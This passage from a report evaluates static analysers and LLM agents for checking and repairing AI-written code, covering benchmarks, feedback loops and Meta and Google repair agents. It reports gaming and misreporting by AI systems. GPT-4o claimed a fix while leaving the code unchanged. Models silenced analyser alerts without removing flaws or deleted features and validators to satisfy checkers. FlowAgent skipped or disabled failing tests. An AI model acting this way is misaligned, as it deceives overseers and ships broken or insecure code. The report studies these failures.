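The totals exaggerate the difference between GPT-4o and the human developers, because the human patches were finished work that had already compiled, whereas GPT-4o's were first drafts. Without the errors that stop compilation, GPT-4o has 88 alerts and the developers have 61. Unsafe conversions account for all of that remaining difference, and GPT-4o had fewer null dereferences. FFmpeg accounted for 128 of GPT-4o's 159 alerts and 56 of the 61 on human code, so the comparison mostly reflects one project. Nobody sorted the alerts into real defects and false positives. Qwen3-Coder, another of the models,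 had fewer alerts than the human developers, but 44 of its patches were empty or incomplete.

GPT-4o's patches passed 124 of the 143 test suites that Chong and colleagues could run on them. Two PhD students then compared every patch with the human solution and traced what it did on relevant inputs. They judged only 69 of the 212 patches correct, so at least 55 of the patches that passed were incorrect. On FFmpeg, GPT-4o's patches passed all 56 test suites, but only 10 of its 75 patches were correct.

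This was possible because many of the original changes had not added a test for the bug they fixed. A patch could then pass the tests without fixing the bug. In 15 cases GPT-4o returned the code unchanged. In one, the task was to fix a crash in a hash table, a structure for looking up values by key, when a key was null. GPT-4o changed none of the three functions involved but reported that it had fixed the problem. An analyser that reports only what a diff introduces raises no alert on an unchanged file, so neither the tests nor the analyser can detect that the work is missing.

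GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models working as agents with tools and repeated attempts would solve more of these tasks, so the study is poor evidence of how often AI-written patches are wrong today. The weakness it found in the checks does not depend on the model, because a test suite that does not test the requested change cannot show that a human or an AI made it.

### Failure rates from a vendor's own scanner

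Companies that sell analysers publish some of the most widely quoted figures on AI-written code. One of them, Veracode, reported in July 2025 that AI models introduced vulnerabilities in 45% of its tests. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the figure at 44% in July 2026. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced that the average pass rate had risen to 62%, a failure rate of 38%. The best models passed 73% of the tests.

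Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test in which a model completes a function from a comment. Each of the 80 tasks has both secure and insecure solutions, and there are five tasks for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses. Veracode's own analyser then classifies the result as secure or insecure.

The result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Veracode picked situations with a known potential for vulnerabilities, so its 45% figure does not estimate how much AI-written code in general is insecure. The average also depends on which weaknesses are tested, because pass rates vary widely between them. In July 2026, models passed 87% of the tests for weak cryptography and 83% of those for SQL injection. They passed only 15% of those for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, and 12%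 of those for log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records.

The published average is hard to reproduce. With equal numbers of tasks for each weakness, it would be 49%, not 56%, so Veracode must have weighted or excluded some results. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, found no task counts by language or weakness in the October 2026 announcement. Vonk also found that results for cryptography and SQL injection had barely moved since July, while those for cross-site scripting had risen from 15% to 18%. Most of the average's six-point rise must therefore have come from log injection. Veracode (2025) gave GPT-5 Mini 72%, but the October 2026 announcement described 73% as breaking a previous high of 68%, so scores from different editions may not be comparable.

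The results depend on the scanner as much as on the tasks, because a model passes if the scanner misses a flaw and fails if it flags safe code. A short function often doesn't show whether its input comes from an untrusted user or is cleaned elsewhere in the program, so the scanner's assumptions may determine the result. For instance, a company whose logging library already removes line breaks is much less exposed to forged log entries than a scan of one function suggests. The tests also cover only weaknesses the scanner can look for, and none of the four tested is a missing permission check.

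This circularity is worst when a model revises its code using an analyser's alerts and the same analyser then scores the result. Lunghi and colleagues scored such programs on RiskyPy with both the analysers and the independent judge, comparing four methods of guiding a model against no guidance on each of three models. When scored by the analysers, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. When scored by the independent judge, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only 2 of the 12. They describe scoring with the analysers as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

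*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) notes that static analysis is widely used both to evaluate secure code generation and as a reward signal, the score that training teaches a model to increase. A model rewarded for avoiding alerts could learn to write code that the analyser cannot judge, and so produce fewer alerts even if its code became no safer.

### Detection by kind of defect

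For the five kinds of defect introduced at the start, the evidence is strongest for invented library features and weakest for data races. None of the benchmarks divides defects in exactly this way, so the table matches each kind with the closest measurement.

| Kind of defect | How well analysers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and null errors | They find real errors, but nobody has measured how many they miss in AI-written code | Chong and colleagues counted alerts without checking them or looking for missed errors. In human-written OpenSSL code, half of Pulse-X's 30 reports were real |
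| Data races | Unknown for AI-written code | The CONCUR benchmark found races common in AI-written concurrent programs but did not measure analysers. Developers at Facebook fixed about half of RacerD's reports, mostly on human-written code |
| Untrusted data reaching dangerous operations | Partial detection with many false alarms, at least for fast pattern-based tools | On BaxBench, whose exploits also cover other flaws, Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit flagged 32% and 42% of exploitable servers from the two models with enough working programs |
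| Calls to things that do not exist | Reliable for undeclared names in compiled languages, uneven in Python | Compilers rejected most of the failed programs that Nogueira and colleagues collected. Pyright flagged 14% to 85% of programs with invented features, sometimes for the wrong reason, according to Miranda-Pena and colleagues |
| Logic and authorisation errors | Poor, unless somebody has written the rule down | Semgrep and Bandit flagged 4% to 6% of insecure programs on SecEvalPlus, many of which had flaws with no recognisable pattern. Nine free tools missed 23 of the 31 defects that Wynter planted |

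## Giving the analyser's alerts back to the model that wrote the code

A company can send an analyser's alerts to the model that wrote the code and ask for a revision, instead of waiting for a person to act on them. This repairs some defects with little human effort, but it makes a clean result harder to interpret, because a model can clear an alert without fixing the defect that caused it.

### Generate, analyse, revise

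Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, tested a simple version of this loop with GPT-4o on 470 security-related Python tasks. Bandit and Pylint analysed the model's first attempt, and a program inserted the text of each selected alert just above the code it concerned. GPT-4o then rewrote the whole solution. In outline, the loop was:

```text
code = first attempt
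repeat up to 10 times, while alerts remain:
    new = the model's revision of code, given the alerts
    if new scores at least as well as code:
        code = new
```

The score fell by 30 points for a severe security alert and by 3 for a style alert. A program that failed its tests scored minus infinity, so it could never replace one that passed.

Over ten rounds of feedback, the share of programs with a Bandit alert fell from about 44% to about 14%, and the share passing their tests rose from about 37% to 47%. Bandit supplied both the alerts and the security score, so the first result shows only that GPT-4o produced code with fewer Bandit alerts. About 5% of the rounds introduced a new security problem.

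One of the proposed revisions shows why the loop also needs tests. The original code counted the rows in a database table:

```python
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
cursor.execute(query)
```

Bandit flagged the f-string as a possible SQL injection, and GPT-4o replaced it with the standard remedy of sending the command and the value separately:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
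```

The alert disappears, but the database rejects this command every time, because a `?` can replace only a value, not a table name. The function catches the error, prints it and returns nothing. Any test that counts the rows of a real table would reveal the failure.

### Interrupting the model as it writes

Rewriting a whole program for each round of alerts takes a lot of computation. Lunghi and colleagues developed two methods that intervene earlier by running Semgrep each time the model finishes a line, if the code so far is valid Python.

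In the method called Steering, an alert from the analyser stops generation, and the controlling program deletes the flagged line and everything after it. The program then adds the alert and a recommendation written in advance for the rule that triggered it to the end of the model's instructions, and the model continues from the last remaining line. For example, if a model imports Python's standard XML parser, which a malicious file can exploit, the analyser Semgrep flags the import. The program deletes it and recommends the `defusedxml` library, and the model writes the safer import instead.

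If the same alert comes back, the program deletes all the code and the model starts again, because an early decision may have caused the problem. For example, a model that has imported a package tends to use it. After five rollbacks, the model finishes the code with the analyser switched off.

The other method, Comment, leaves the instructions unchanged. The model writes a comment before each block of code, saying what it will do next. When Semgrep raises an alert, the program goes back to the last such comment before the flagged line and adds another, which begins "I will avoid this issue" and gives Semgrep's message.

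Lunghi and colleagues compared these methods with FDSP, in which the model turns Bandit's report into several candidate fixes and tries each, and with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code without an analyser. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the benchmark most favourable to analysers. It also shows how many output tokens (the fragments of text that a model generates) each method used, relative to writing the program once.

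| Method | Works and is secure | Works | Secure | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5% | 96.3% | 54.3% | 1.0× |
| Comment | 45.7% | 81.3% | 60.3% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 64.4% | 82.2% | 77.6% | 1.7× |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 77.6% | 86.8% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 89.5% | 72.6% | 18.3× |

Steering achieved almost as much as FDSP with less than a fifth of the tokens, though about one program in seven stopped working. Self-Refine came within a percentage point of Steering, which suggests that much of the improvement came from having the model reconsider its code and did not require an analyser. Steering was slower than FDSP despite using fewer tokens, because of the time spent running Semgrep after every line and restarting the model. It took 9.6 times as long as unguided generation, compared with 8.0 times for FDSP.

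Neither of the other two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, improved significantly with any method on any benchmark. The type of fix helps to explain the difference. Replacing an XML parser usually means changing one import, but removing `eval` from a program that uses it to calculate a formula means writing code to interpret the formula. When Semgrep's `eval` rule interrupted generation, DeepSeek produced a working, secure program in 21 of 33 cases and broke no program that had worked before. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23 working programs. Lunghi and colleagues recommend passing on only alerts with a simple local fix, and only to capable models. However, the three models differ in age and origin as well as ability, and none worked as an agent that could run its own code.

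### When an alert contradicts the task

The models in this experiment often acted on false alarms, which Lunghi and colleagues call overcompliance. Developers tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves the code unchanged. On BaxBench, Semgrep flags the network setting that the tests need to reach each server from outside. Steering's instructions were to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, but the models still removed the setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule interrupted generation and the server written without guidance had worked.

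With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's servers that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and an exploit cannot reach a server that accepts no outside connections. The share that both worked and resisted the exploits fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. With FDSP, only 2.4% of the servers worked.

Models do not always change the code that an alert flags. Another Semgrep rule flags programs that fetch a web address supplied by the user. Many RiskyPy tasks require this, and DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that telling a model to use its judgement is not enough, and that companies should remove alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them. They also suggest requiring the model either to fix the flagged code or to explain why the task needs it.

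*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a similar agent, which first searches the project to decide whether an alert is a false positive. If the alert is correct, the agent repairs the code; otherwise it suppresses the alert. Before accepting either change, it builds the project, reruns the analyser to confirm that the alert has gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests.

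One alert they examined flagged a private field in a Java class as unused. According to the rule's documentation, such fields should be deleted, but the Lombok library was generating a constructor that used this one, so deleting it would have broken the program. A later version of the analyser recognises this pattern.

On 1,000 alerts from 106 Java projects, the agent classed 30.4% as false positives, and 96.8% of its changes passed all three checks. Joos and colleagues inspected 291 cases, each for a different rule, and judged 86.3% of the fixes correct. They also found that about 8% of the classifications were wrong. If an agent suppresses a correct alert, the analyser stops reporting a real defect, and the change still passes all three checks if the tests don't exercise that defect.

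### What happens when the analyser becomes the target

A model can also clear an alert without fixing the weakness, even when it isn't trying to suppress the alert. For example, replacing an f-string with `join` clears Bandit's SQL alert but leaves the injection vulnerability in place.

Lunghi and colleagues looked for such outcomes by comparing programs written with and without Steering. On RiskyPy, in 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases where a rule had interrupted generation, the program worked and no longer triggered the alert but was still insecure. They label these cases "silenced" and treat the figures as upper bounds, because the judge assessed whole programs and some may have contained a different weakness that Semgrep had never flagged.

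This helps explain why the independent judge confirmed only 2 of the 12 gains that the analysers showed on RiskyPy. Both were DeepSeek's, one with Steering and one with FDSP. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. When the larger Qwen model used FDSP, the share of its programs that worked and raised no alerts rose from 19.2% to 47.0%, but the share that worked and were secure fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

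Revising code in response to the analyser's alerts makes the analyser a less reliable measure of security. Suppose 40 of 100 programs are insecure, and the analyser flags 30 of those and none of the secure ones. The model clears all 30 alerts by fixing 15 programs and rewriting the other 15 so that the analyser's rules no longer match them. The analyser then flags no programs, although 25 are still insecure.

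| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure programs | 40 | 25 |
| Programs with no alert | 70 | 100 |
| Insecure share of programs with no alert | 14% | 25% |

The code is safer overall, but a clean result is now weaker evidence that a particular program is secure. All 100 programs would also be free of alerts if the model had fixed all 30, or none of them, so the analyser's results can't be used to tell these outcomes apart. Checking with a second analyser helps only if its rules differ. Bandit's alerts fell along with Semgrep's in these experiments, but the two tools share rules for the most common patterns.

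Code that does not work distorts the measure further, because an analyser may report no flaws in a program that does nothing. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) tested methods for making models write safer code and found that 37% to 60% of the programs did not work. Analysers classed a disproportionate number of these as secure. They rated 64.8% to 98.5% of the output secure, but only 3.0% to 13.3% was both secure and working. Not all of this gap is analyser error, because the second figure counts only programs that satisfied every analyser and passed their tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that some methods had improved security simply by removing the code that contained the vulnerability.

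A feedback loop also uses more computing than a single attempt, so a fair comparison should give the alternative the same budget. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared the loop with generating several separate programs and keeping the best, using a ranking that took an analyser's alerts into account. The study tested four models and gave both methods the same budget of 4, 8 or 16 model calls. The loop did clearly better only on the number of issues counted by its own analyser. A separate judge rated the loop's code lower for all four models.

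The loop also reduced correctness by up to 9.9 percentage points on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems, even though it ran the public tests. That loss may be specific to this benchmark, because its problems were probably in the models' training data. On problems from programming contests held after the models were trained, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. In a review of 628 studies, Kadam found the same problem in training, where some models rewarded on a single automatic measure learned to write trivial code that scored well.

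### Deleting the feature to clear the violation

A coding agent can satisfy a checker more quickly by deleting the code that breaks the rule than by fixing it. Wynter measured how often this happens, using the 25 pull requests with planted defects and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model made 125 repair attempts, five for each pull request. In one arrangement it reviewed the change alone, and in another it received the findings of CodeAssure, the commercial checker.

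Most of the deletions involved a file that the pull request had added. If a new module in the data layer imports code from the web layer against the project's rules, deleting the module removes both the violation and the feature. The largest model, Fable 5.1, removed the feature in 44 of its 125 runs when working alone. CodeAssure can report such deletions as a separate problem, and Wynter ran the experiment both with and without that check.

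| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repaired:** working alone | 26% | 46% | 45% |
| With findings, deletion check off | 54% | 70% | 85% |
| With findings and deletion check | 69% | 90% | 93% |
| **Feature removed:** working alone | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| With findings, deletion check off | 15% | 23% | 14% |
| With findings and deletion check | 6% | 2% | 0% |

A run counts as repaired here only if the defect is gone, the code compiles and the feature is still there. The analyser's findings alone greatly increased repairs, because the agents no longer had to discover the project's rules. But the findings did little to stop Haiku and Sonnet from deleting features. Working alone, Fable got rid of the defect in 80% of runs and Sonnet in 72%, but their repair rates, which exclude runs that deleted the feature, were almost equal.

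The deletion check looks only for missing or emptied files, so it misses smaller removals. In 21 of the study's Python repairs, the agent kept the file but deleted a validator, the code that checks whether incoming data is acceptable. The deletion satisfied the rule about which layer may import which, but it also removed the behaviour that the pull request was meant to add.

An incomplete list of findings can also make an agent do worse. On one pull request, CodeAssure reported only one of the four broken calls to a function, and Haiku fixed only that call in four of its five runs. Without the checker, it had fixed all four calls every time. The larger models avoided the problem by giving the function's new parameter a default value, which fixed every call at once.

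Giving agents CodeAssure's results did prevent some unnecessary edits. On the five correct pull requests, agents asked to review and fix the change edited code in most runs, and Fable deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs. With CodeAssure's results, which listed nothing to fix, agents left all five pull requests unchanged in every run. However, the instructions also differed, because the agents with CodeAssure were asked to fix reported findings rather than look for problems.

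The comparison of repair rates has similar limits. Agents with the checker could take a second session, and no agent could compile code or run tests while working. Wynter, whose company sells the checker, did not run the projects' own tests on the repairs, so some repairs that compiled may still be wrong.

### Repair agents at Meta and Google

Meta and Google have both deployed agents that start from a failing test instead of an analyser's alert. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Engineering Agent, built on the company's Llama models. When a test fails in landed code, the agent receives the error message and the record of where the program failed. It then alternates between reasoning and taking one action, such as searching the code, editing a file or running the test. After an edit, static analysers check the result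 and return any errors to the agent.

Maddila and colleagues tested how much each kind of feedback helped on 123 past failures that engineers had fixed. They counted a failure as solved if the broken test passed.

| Feedback to the agent | Solved in one attempt | Runs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Static analysis | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Test results | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| Both | 42.3% | 0.2% |

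The agent solved about seven more failures with static analysis alone than with no feedback. When it received static analysis as well as test results, it solved about two fewer than with test results alone, a difference too small to mean much, but it made fewer errors while working. Meta used both kinds of feedback in production.

Meta showed a patch to engineers only if it passed testing and a language model judged that an engineer would accept it. To calibrate this judge, engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches and found 187 unacceptable. The judge rejected 72 of these, along with 11 of the 57 acceptable patches. This means 87% of its rejections were correct, but it would still have let 115 unacceptable patches through. Patches that passed the judge then went through Meta's wider automated tests and on to a human reviewer.

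From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 diffs. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and landed 405, or 25.5% of those published. Maddila and colleagues analysed 100 comments and found that 47 concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. Some engineers complained that the agent had simply reverted the change that broke the test, so Meta added a check that measures how closely a patch resembles a revert. One patch would have removed a setting that a running system still used, but engineers could not have learned this from the code or the test.

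Google's FlowAgent works earlier, on changes that have not yet landed. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026) found in *Catching Developers in the Flow* that developers typically made their next edit 27 minutes after learning that a test had failed. A fix that arrives later is often useless. FlowAgent has up to 30 minutes to edit the code, build it and run the tests, and its median time to a successful fix is just under 10 minutes. It posts a fix only if the failing tests now pass and the developer hasn't changed the code in the meantime.

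Before the launch, three experienced developers examined its fixes for 195 failures and judged 131 of them (67%) correct. They did not own the code, so they may have misjudged what some of its authors intended. The acceptance rate in production, from October 2025 onwards, is much lower:

| Stage | Changes | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | |
| It found one that passed the tests | 421,818 | 54% |
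| Google showed the fix to the developer | 295,508 | 70% |
| The developer opened it | 65,069 | 22% |
| The developer applied it | 28,554 | 44% |

Developers applied 9.7% of the fixes that Google showed them. They never opened most of the others, so the unapplied fixes weren't necessarily wrong. Some developers had already started their own repair, and others read the suggestion and typed the correction themselves. Meta's 25.5% is not directly comparable because its agent sent finished diffs to reviewers, while Google offered suggestions to developers already working on the code.

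Some of FlowAgent's fixes made the tests pass without repairing anything. It marked a failing test with `@Ignore`, which tells the test runner to skip it. In another case it wrapped a test's check in code that caught and discarded the resulting error. It also sometimes undid the developer's change or commented out tests, despite instructions in its prompt not to. Ziftci and colleagues are adding a step to detect deleted tests and reverted changes before a developer sees the fix.

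FlowAgent currently works only on changes written by people, who usually know what the test is meant to check and can reject a fix that disables it. Google plans to extend FlowAgent to AI-written changes, where the person responsible may not know the code or the test.

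## Language models as reviewers, test writers and authors of analysis rules

A repair agent needs an alert or a failed test to start from, and language models can produce these too. They can read code for defects, judge whether a patch works, write tests for a new diff, or write rules for a conventional analyser. They make mistakes in all of these tasks, so their value depends on how people or other tools catch those mistakes.

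### Finding logic bugs by reading the code

A fuzzer detects crashes, and an analyser detects violations of its rules. A logic bug may cause neither, because the program can break an invariant, a condition its developers take for granted, and keep running. For example, if a database returns nine rows when ten match a query, nothing in the output shows that one is missing.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs. In agentic code review, the model reads the source, identifies places where the code might break an invariant and tests them. In an informal correctness proof, the model writes an argument in ordinary language that the code obeys its invariants, and a failed step points to a bug. The other two methods combine the model with a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine.

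*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment that used 21 known bugs: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the code from before each fix and submitted inputs that might expose the bug. A bug counted as found if the fixed and unfixed versions gave different results on one of those inputs. The model had to infer the invariant from the code in the blind trials, while the researchers supplied it in the informed trials.

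| Method | Found, blind | Found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 | 1 |

The simplest methods worked best. In the informed trial of symbolic execution, the model found 13 bugs just by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them. The large difference between the columns suggests that Mythos 5 had more trouble working out what the code should do than finding where the code failed to do it.

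These scores don't measure how many false reports a developer would have to read. The model had three runs at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with no penalty for wrong ones. The grading also relied on a fixed version of the program, which doesn't exist for an unknown bug, so somebody would have to decide whether an output is wrong.

Newer models did much better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the bugs had been public since 2016, so they may have been in the models' training data. Such exposure cannot explain the previously undisclosed bugs that Anthropic's researchers found in macOS, the Rust compiler, the chip security project Caliptra and the Linux eBPF verifier. The verifier is itself a static analyser, which tracks ranges of values to decide whether a small program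 is safe to run inside the Linux kernel.

### More reports than people can check

Anthropic also used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities by May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. More recent totals from Anthropic (2026) cover all its Claude models, so the two columns below don't describe exactly the same scan.

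| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the project's maintainers. This catches false reports, but it is slow, and 31,590 candidates still had no outside review in November. Anthropic gives priority to bugs that look serious, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample and the 94.2% figure may not hold for the rest. Confirmed bugs make up 16% of all candidates.

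A confirmed bug is not always worth fixing. Anthropic's count includes bugs already reported and bugs in code that seldom runs. Mythos Preview was also less reliable about severity than about whether a bug existed. Of 1,752 findings it rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as that serious.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, complained that almost none of the bugs had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic publishes hashes in place of the details until the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then confirm that Anthropic has not altered a finding since publishing its hash, but the hash is not evidence that the finding is correct.

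By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. A developer known as pancake, who maintains radare2, a tool for examining compiled programs, as a hobby, signed up for Anthropic's scanner. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake describes receiving 372 reports by email at one in the morning. Each included a way to reproduce the problem, and pancake spotted no false positives. But the reports were hard to handle because the project's policy is to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

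Those reports were easy to test because Anthropic's system had built radare2 with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it misuses memory, and had reproduced the failures before reporting them. Most of the vulnerability records Anthropic has published also concern memory errors. A crash can confirm a memory error in minutes, but confirming that a permission check is missing takes someone who knows who should have permission. The high confirmation rate is therefore weak evidence of how accurate reports of logic and authorisation errors are.

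### Judging a patch without running it

A model can also judge a patch by tracing what the code would do, without running it. This avoids setting up each codebase to run its tests, which takes a lot of work when a company wants to score patches from many codebases to train a model. Ugare and Chandra (2026) studied this approach at Meta in *Agentic Code Reasoning*. Their agent received two patches for the same bug, along with the codebase and its tests, and had to predict whether the two patches would pass and fail the same tests. The agent could search and read files but could not run the project's code.

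One pair of patches concerned Django, a Python web framework, which printed the last two digits of a year wrongly for years before 1000.

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]    # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)       # patch 2
```

The file replaces Python's built-in `format` function with its own, which expects a date. Patch 1 passes it a number, so the program fails with an error. Both lines appear to give 76 for the year 476, though, and a model reasoning freely concluded that the patches were equivalent.

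Ugare and Chandra's remedy is semi-formal reasoning, in which the agent must fill in a template before it answers. In condensed form:

```text
Premises:        what each patch changes and what the tests check
For each test:   with patch 1 it passes or fails, because ...
                 with patch 2 it passes or fails, because ...
Counterexample:  a test with different outcomes, if there is one
Conclusion:      equivalent or not equivalent
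```

To complete the "because" lines, the agent must follow function calls to their definitions. In the Django case, it searched for the definition of `format` and found the one in the file. The method falls between free reasoning and a formal proof, which would require a mathematical description of every language and framework in the codebase.

Ugare and Chandra tested the template with Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs of patches that they had chosen to be difficult.

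| | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Correct on pairs with the same test outcomes | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct on pairs with different test outcomes | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

The percentages imply 100 pairs with the same outcomes and 70 with different ones. With the template, errors fell from 22 to 7 on the same-outcome pairs, but only from 15 to 12 on the different-outcome pairs. A reviewer that treats a broken patch as equivalent to a working one lets a defect through, and the template did little to prevent that mistake.

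In another test, the agent compared 200 patches from a different model against known correct solutions. Opus 4.5 with the template was right 93.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% when it answered in one step without exploring the code. A measure of text similarity was right 73% of the time. A new diff has no known solution to compare it with, so the 93.0% does not estimate how well the agent would review one.

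Some of the remaining errors occurred because the agent assumed what a function did without tracing it, or guessed what a library function did from its name when the source was missing. In others, the agent found real differences but wrongly dismissed them as irrelevant to the tests. In a separate experiment with questions about code, the agent traced five functions thoroughly but gave a confident wrong answer because it missed that later code already handled the case it had flagged as a problem.

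The template's benefit also varied between tasks and models. With the template, Opus 4.5 located all the faulty code in its first five guesses for 47.8% of 90 Java bugs, up from 43.3% without it. Sonnet 4.5's share fell from 31.1% to 30.0%.

A completed template is easier to audit than a record of everything the agent did, but a person still has to read it. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes an automatic check. A language model translates the agent's claims into formal statements, and the system compares them with a formal description of the code. Ugare and Chandra report that this approach has caught incorrect judgements that two programs were equivalent. The check still depends on an accurate translation.

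### Writing tests for one diff

Most automatically generated tests pass when created and are useful later if somebody breaks the code. Becker and colleagues wanted tests that expose a bug in the diff under review. Such a test must pass on the code before the change and fail on the code after it.

A failure of this kind proves only that the diff changed the program's behaviour. Suppose a shop charges 5 for every delivery, and a diff is meant to make delivery free on orders of at least 50. A test that expects a charge of 5 on an order of 60 passes before the change and fails after it, because delivery is now free. If a test that expects a charge of 5 on an order of 20 also fails, the diff has a bug. Becker and colleagues call any test that passes before a change and fails after it a weak catch. A weak catch is also a strong catch if the failure exposes a real bug.

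Meta has used two methods for generating these tests since September 2025. One treats the diff as if it were a bug and asks a model for tests that tell the old and new versions apart. The other starts from the diff's code, title and summary, and works as follows:

1. A model infers what the diff is for and lists ways in which an attempt to do that could go wrong.
2. For each risk, it writes a mutant, a version of the old code with that mistake in it.
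3. It writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant.
4. The system runs the test on the real diff and keeps it if it fails.

| Method | Tests generated | Weak catches per 100 tests | Diffs with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test generation, ignoring the diff | 4,499 | 2.0 | 3.6% |
| Mutants of the old code, ignoring the diff | 754 | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Treating the diff as a bug | 1,621 | 2.5 | 4.0% |
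| Inferring the diff's purpose and risks | 811 | 6.4 | 7.9% |

Inferring a diff's purpose, rather than treating the diff as a bug, roughly doubled the share of diffs with a weak catch. Nearly all weak catches are false alarms, so the 7.9% is not a defect rate.

Filters remove most of the false alarms before a person sees them. One filter uses fixed rules to recognise common faults in the tests, such as a broken test runner or a badly built stand-in for another part of the system. Other rules raise a test's ranking. For instance, a change in behaviour is suspicious if the diff is described as only reorganising the code, because that should leave behaviour the same.

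The second filter is a group of language models that receive the test, its output, the diff and the inferred purpose. Each model rates how likely the change in behaviour was to be unexpected, and the system takes the median rating. Discarding the lowest-rated cases cut human review by about 70%. The models were right about more than 98% of the cases they identified as false alarms, but a filter that rejected everything would also have scored highly because real bugs were rare. Becker and colleagues believe the filter discarded no real bugs, but they did not measure this.

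After filtering, people chose which results to send to engineers. The 41 messages they sent led to the 8 confirmed bugs and 4 averted failures mentioned earlier. In the other four cases, engineers twice added code to guard against the problem and twice abandoned the diff. The system ran overnight and only on diffs that another model had rated high-risk, so the yield would probably be lower on ordinary diffs. Nobody counted the bugs that the tests missed.

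Documentation can also indicate what code should do. Anthropic built an agent that reads a function's name, comments and documentation, infers general properties the function should have, and writes tests for them. If the documentation says that a function returns a sorted list, the test runs the function on many generated lists and checks that each result is in order. Such tests do not need an older version of the code, but they are only as reliable as the documentation and the agent's reading of it.

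### Writing rules for conventional analysers

A model costs money each time it reads a diff, whereas an analyser rule can run on every later diff at little cost. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can write such rules. Each of its 300 tasks gives an agent a past vulnerability, the patch that fixed it and the surrounding code. The agent has 50 minutes to write a rule that detects the same kind of flaw, and can compile and test the rule during that time. It writes the rule for the Clang Static Analyzer if the code is in C or C++, and for CodeQL if it is in Java, Python, JavaScript or Go.

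A hidden verifier then rebuilds the rule from its source and runs it on the code from before and after the fix. The rule must raise an alert on the vulnerable version that it no longer raises on the fixed one. It must also not be written to match only that example, and it must produce few false positives on a wider scan. A language model, Claude Opus 5, judges a sample of the alerts from that scan, and by default the rule fails if more than 25% of them are false. Opus 5 also grades how well the rule describes the flaw and how the agent worked.

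He et al. tested all 21 combinations of seven models and three agent programs. Most of the resulting rules worked on the original example, but far fewer met every requirement.

| Stage | Average over 21 combinations |
|---|---|
| The rule compiled | 78.3% |
| It distinguished the vulnerable code from the fixed code | 73.7% |
| It met every requirement | 32.3% |

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the program OpenCode, passed 45.3% of the tasks. Results were worst in C and C++, where the best model averaged 24.5%, compared with 65.4% for the best model in Python.

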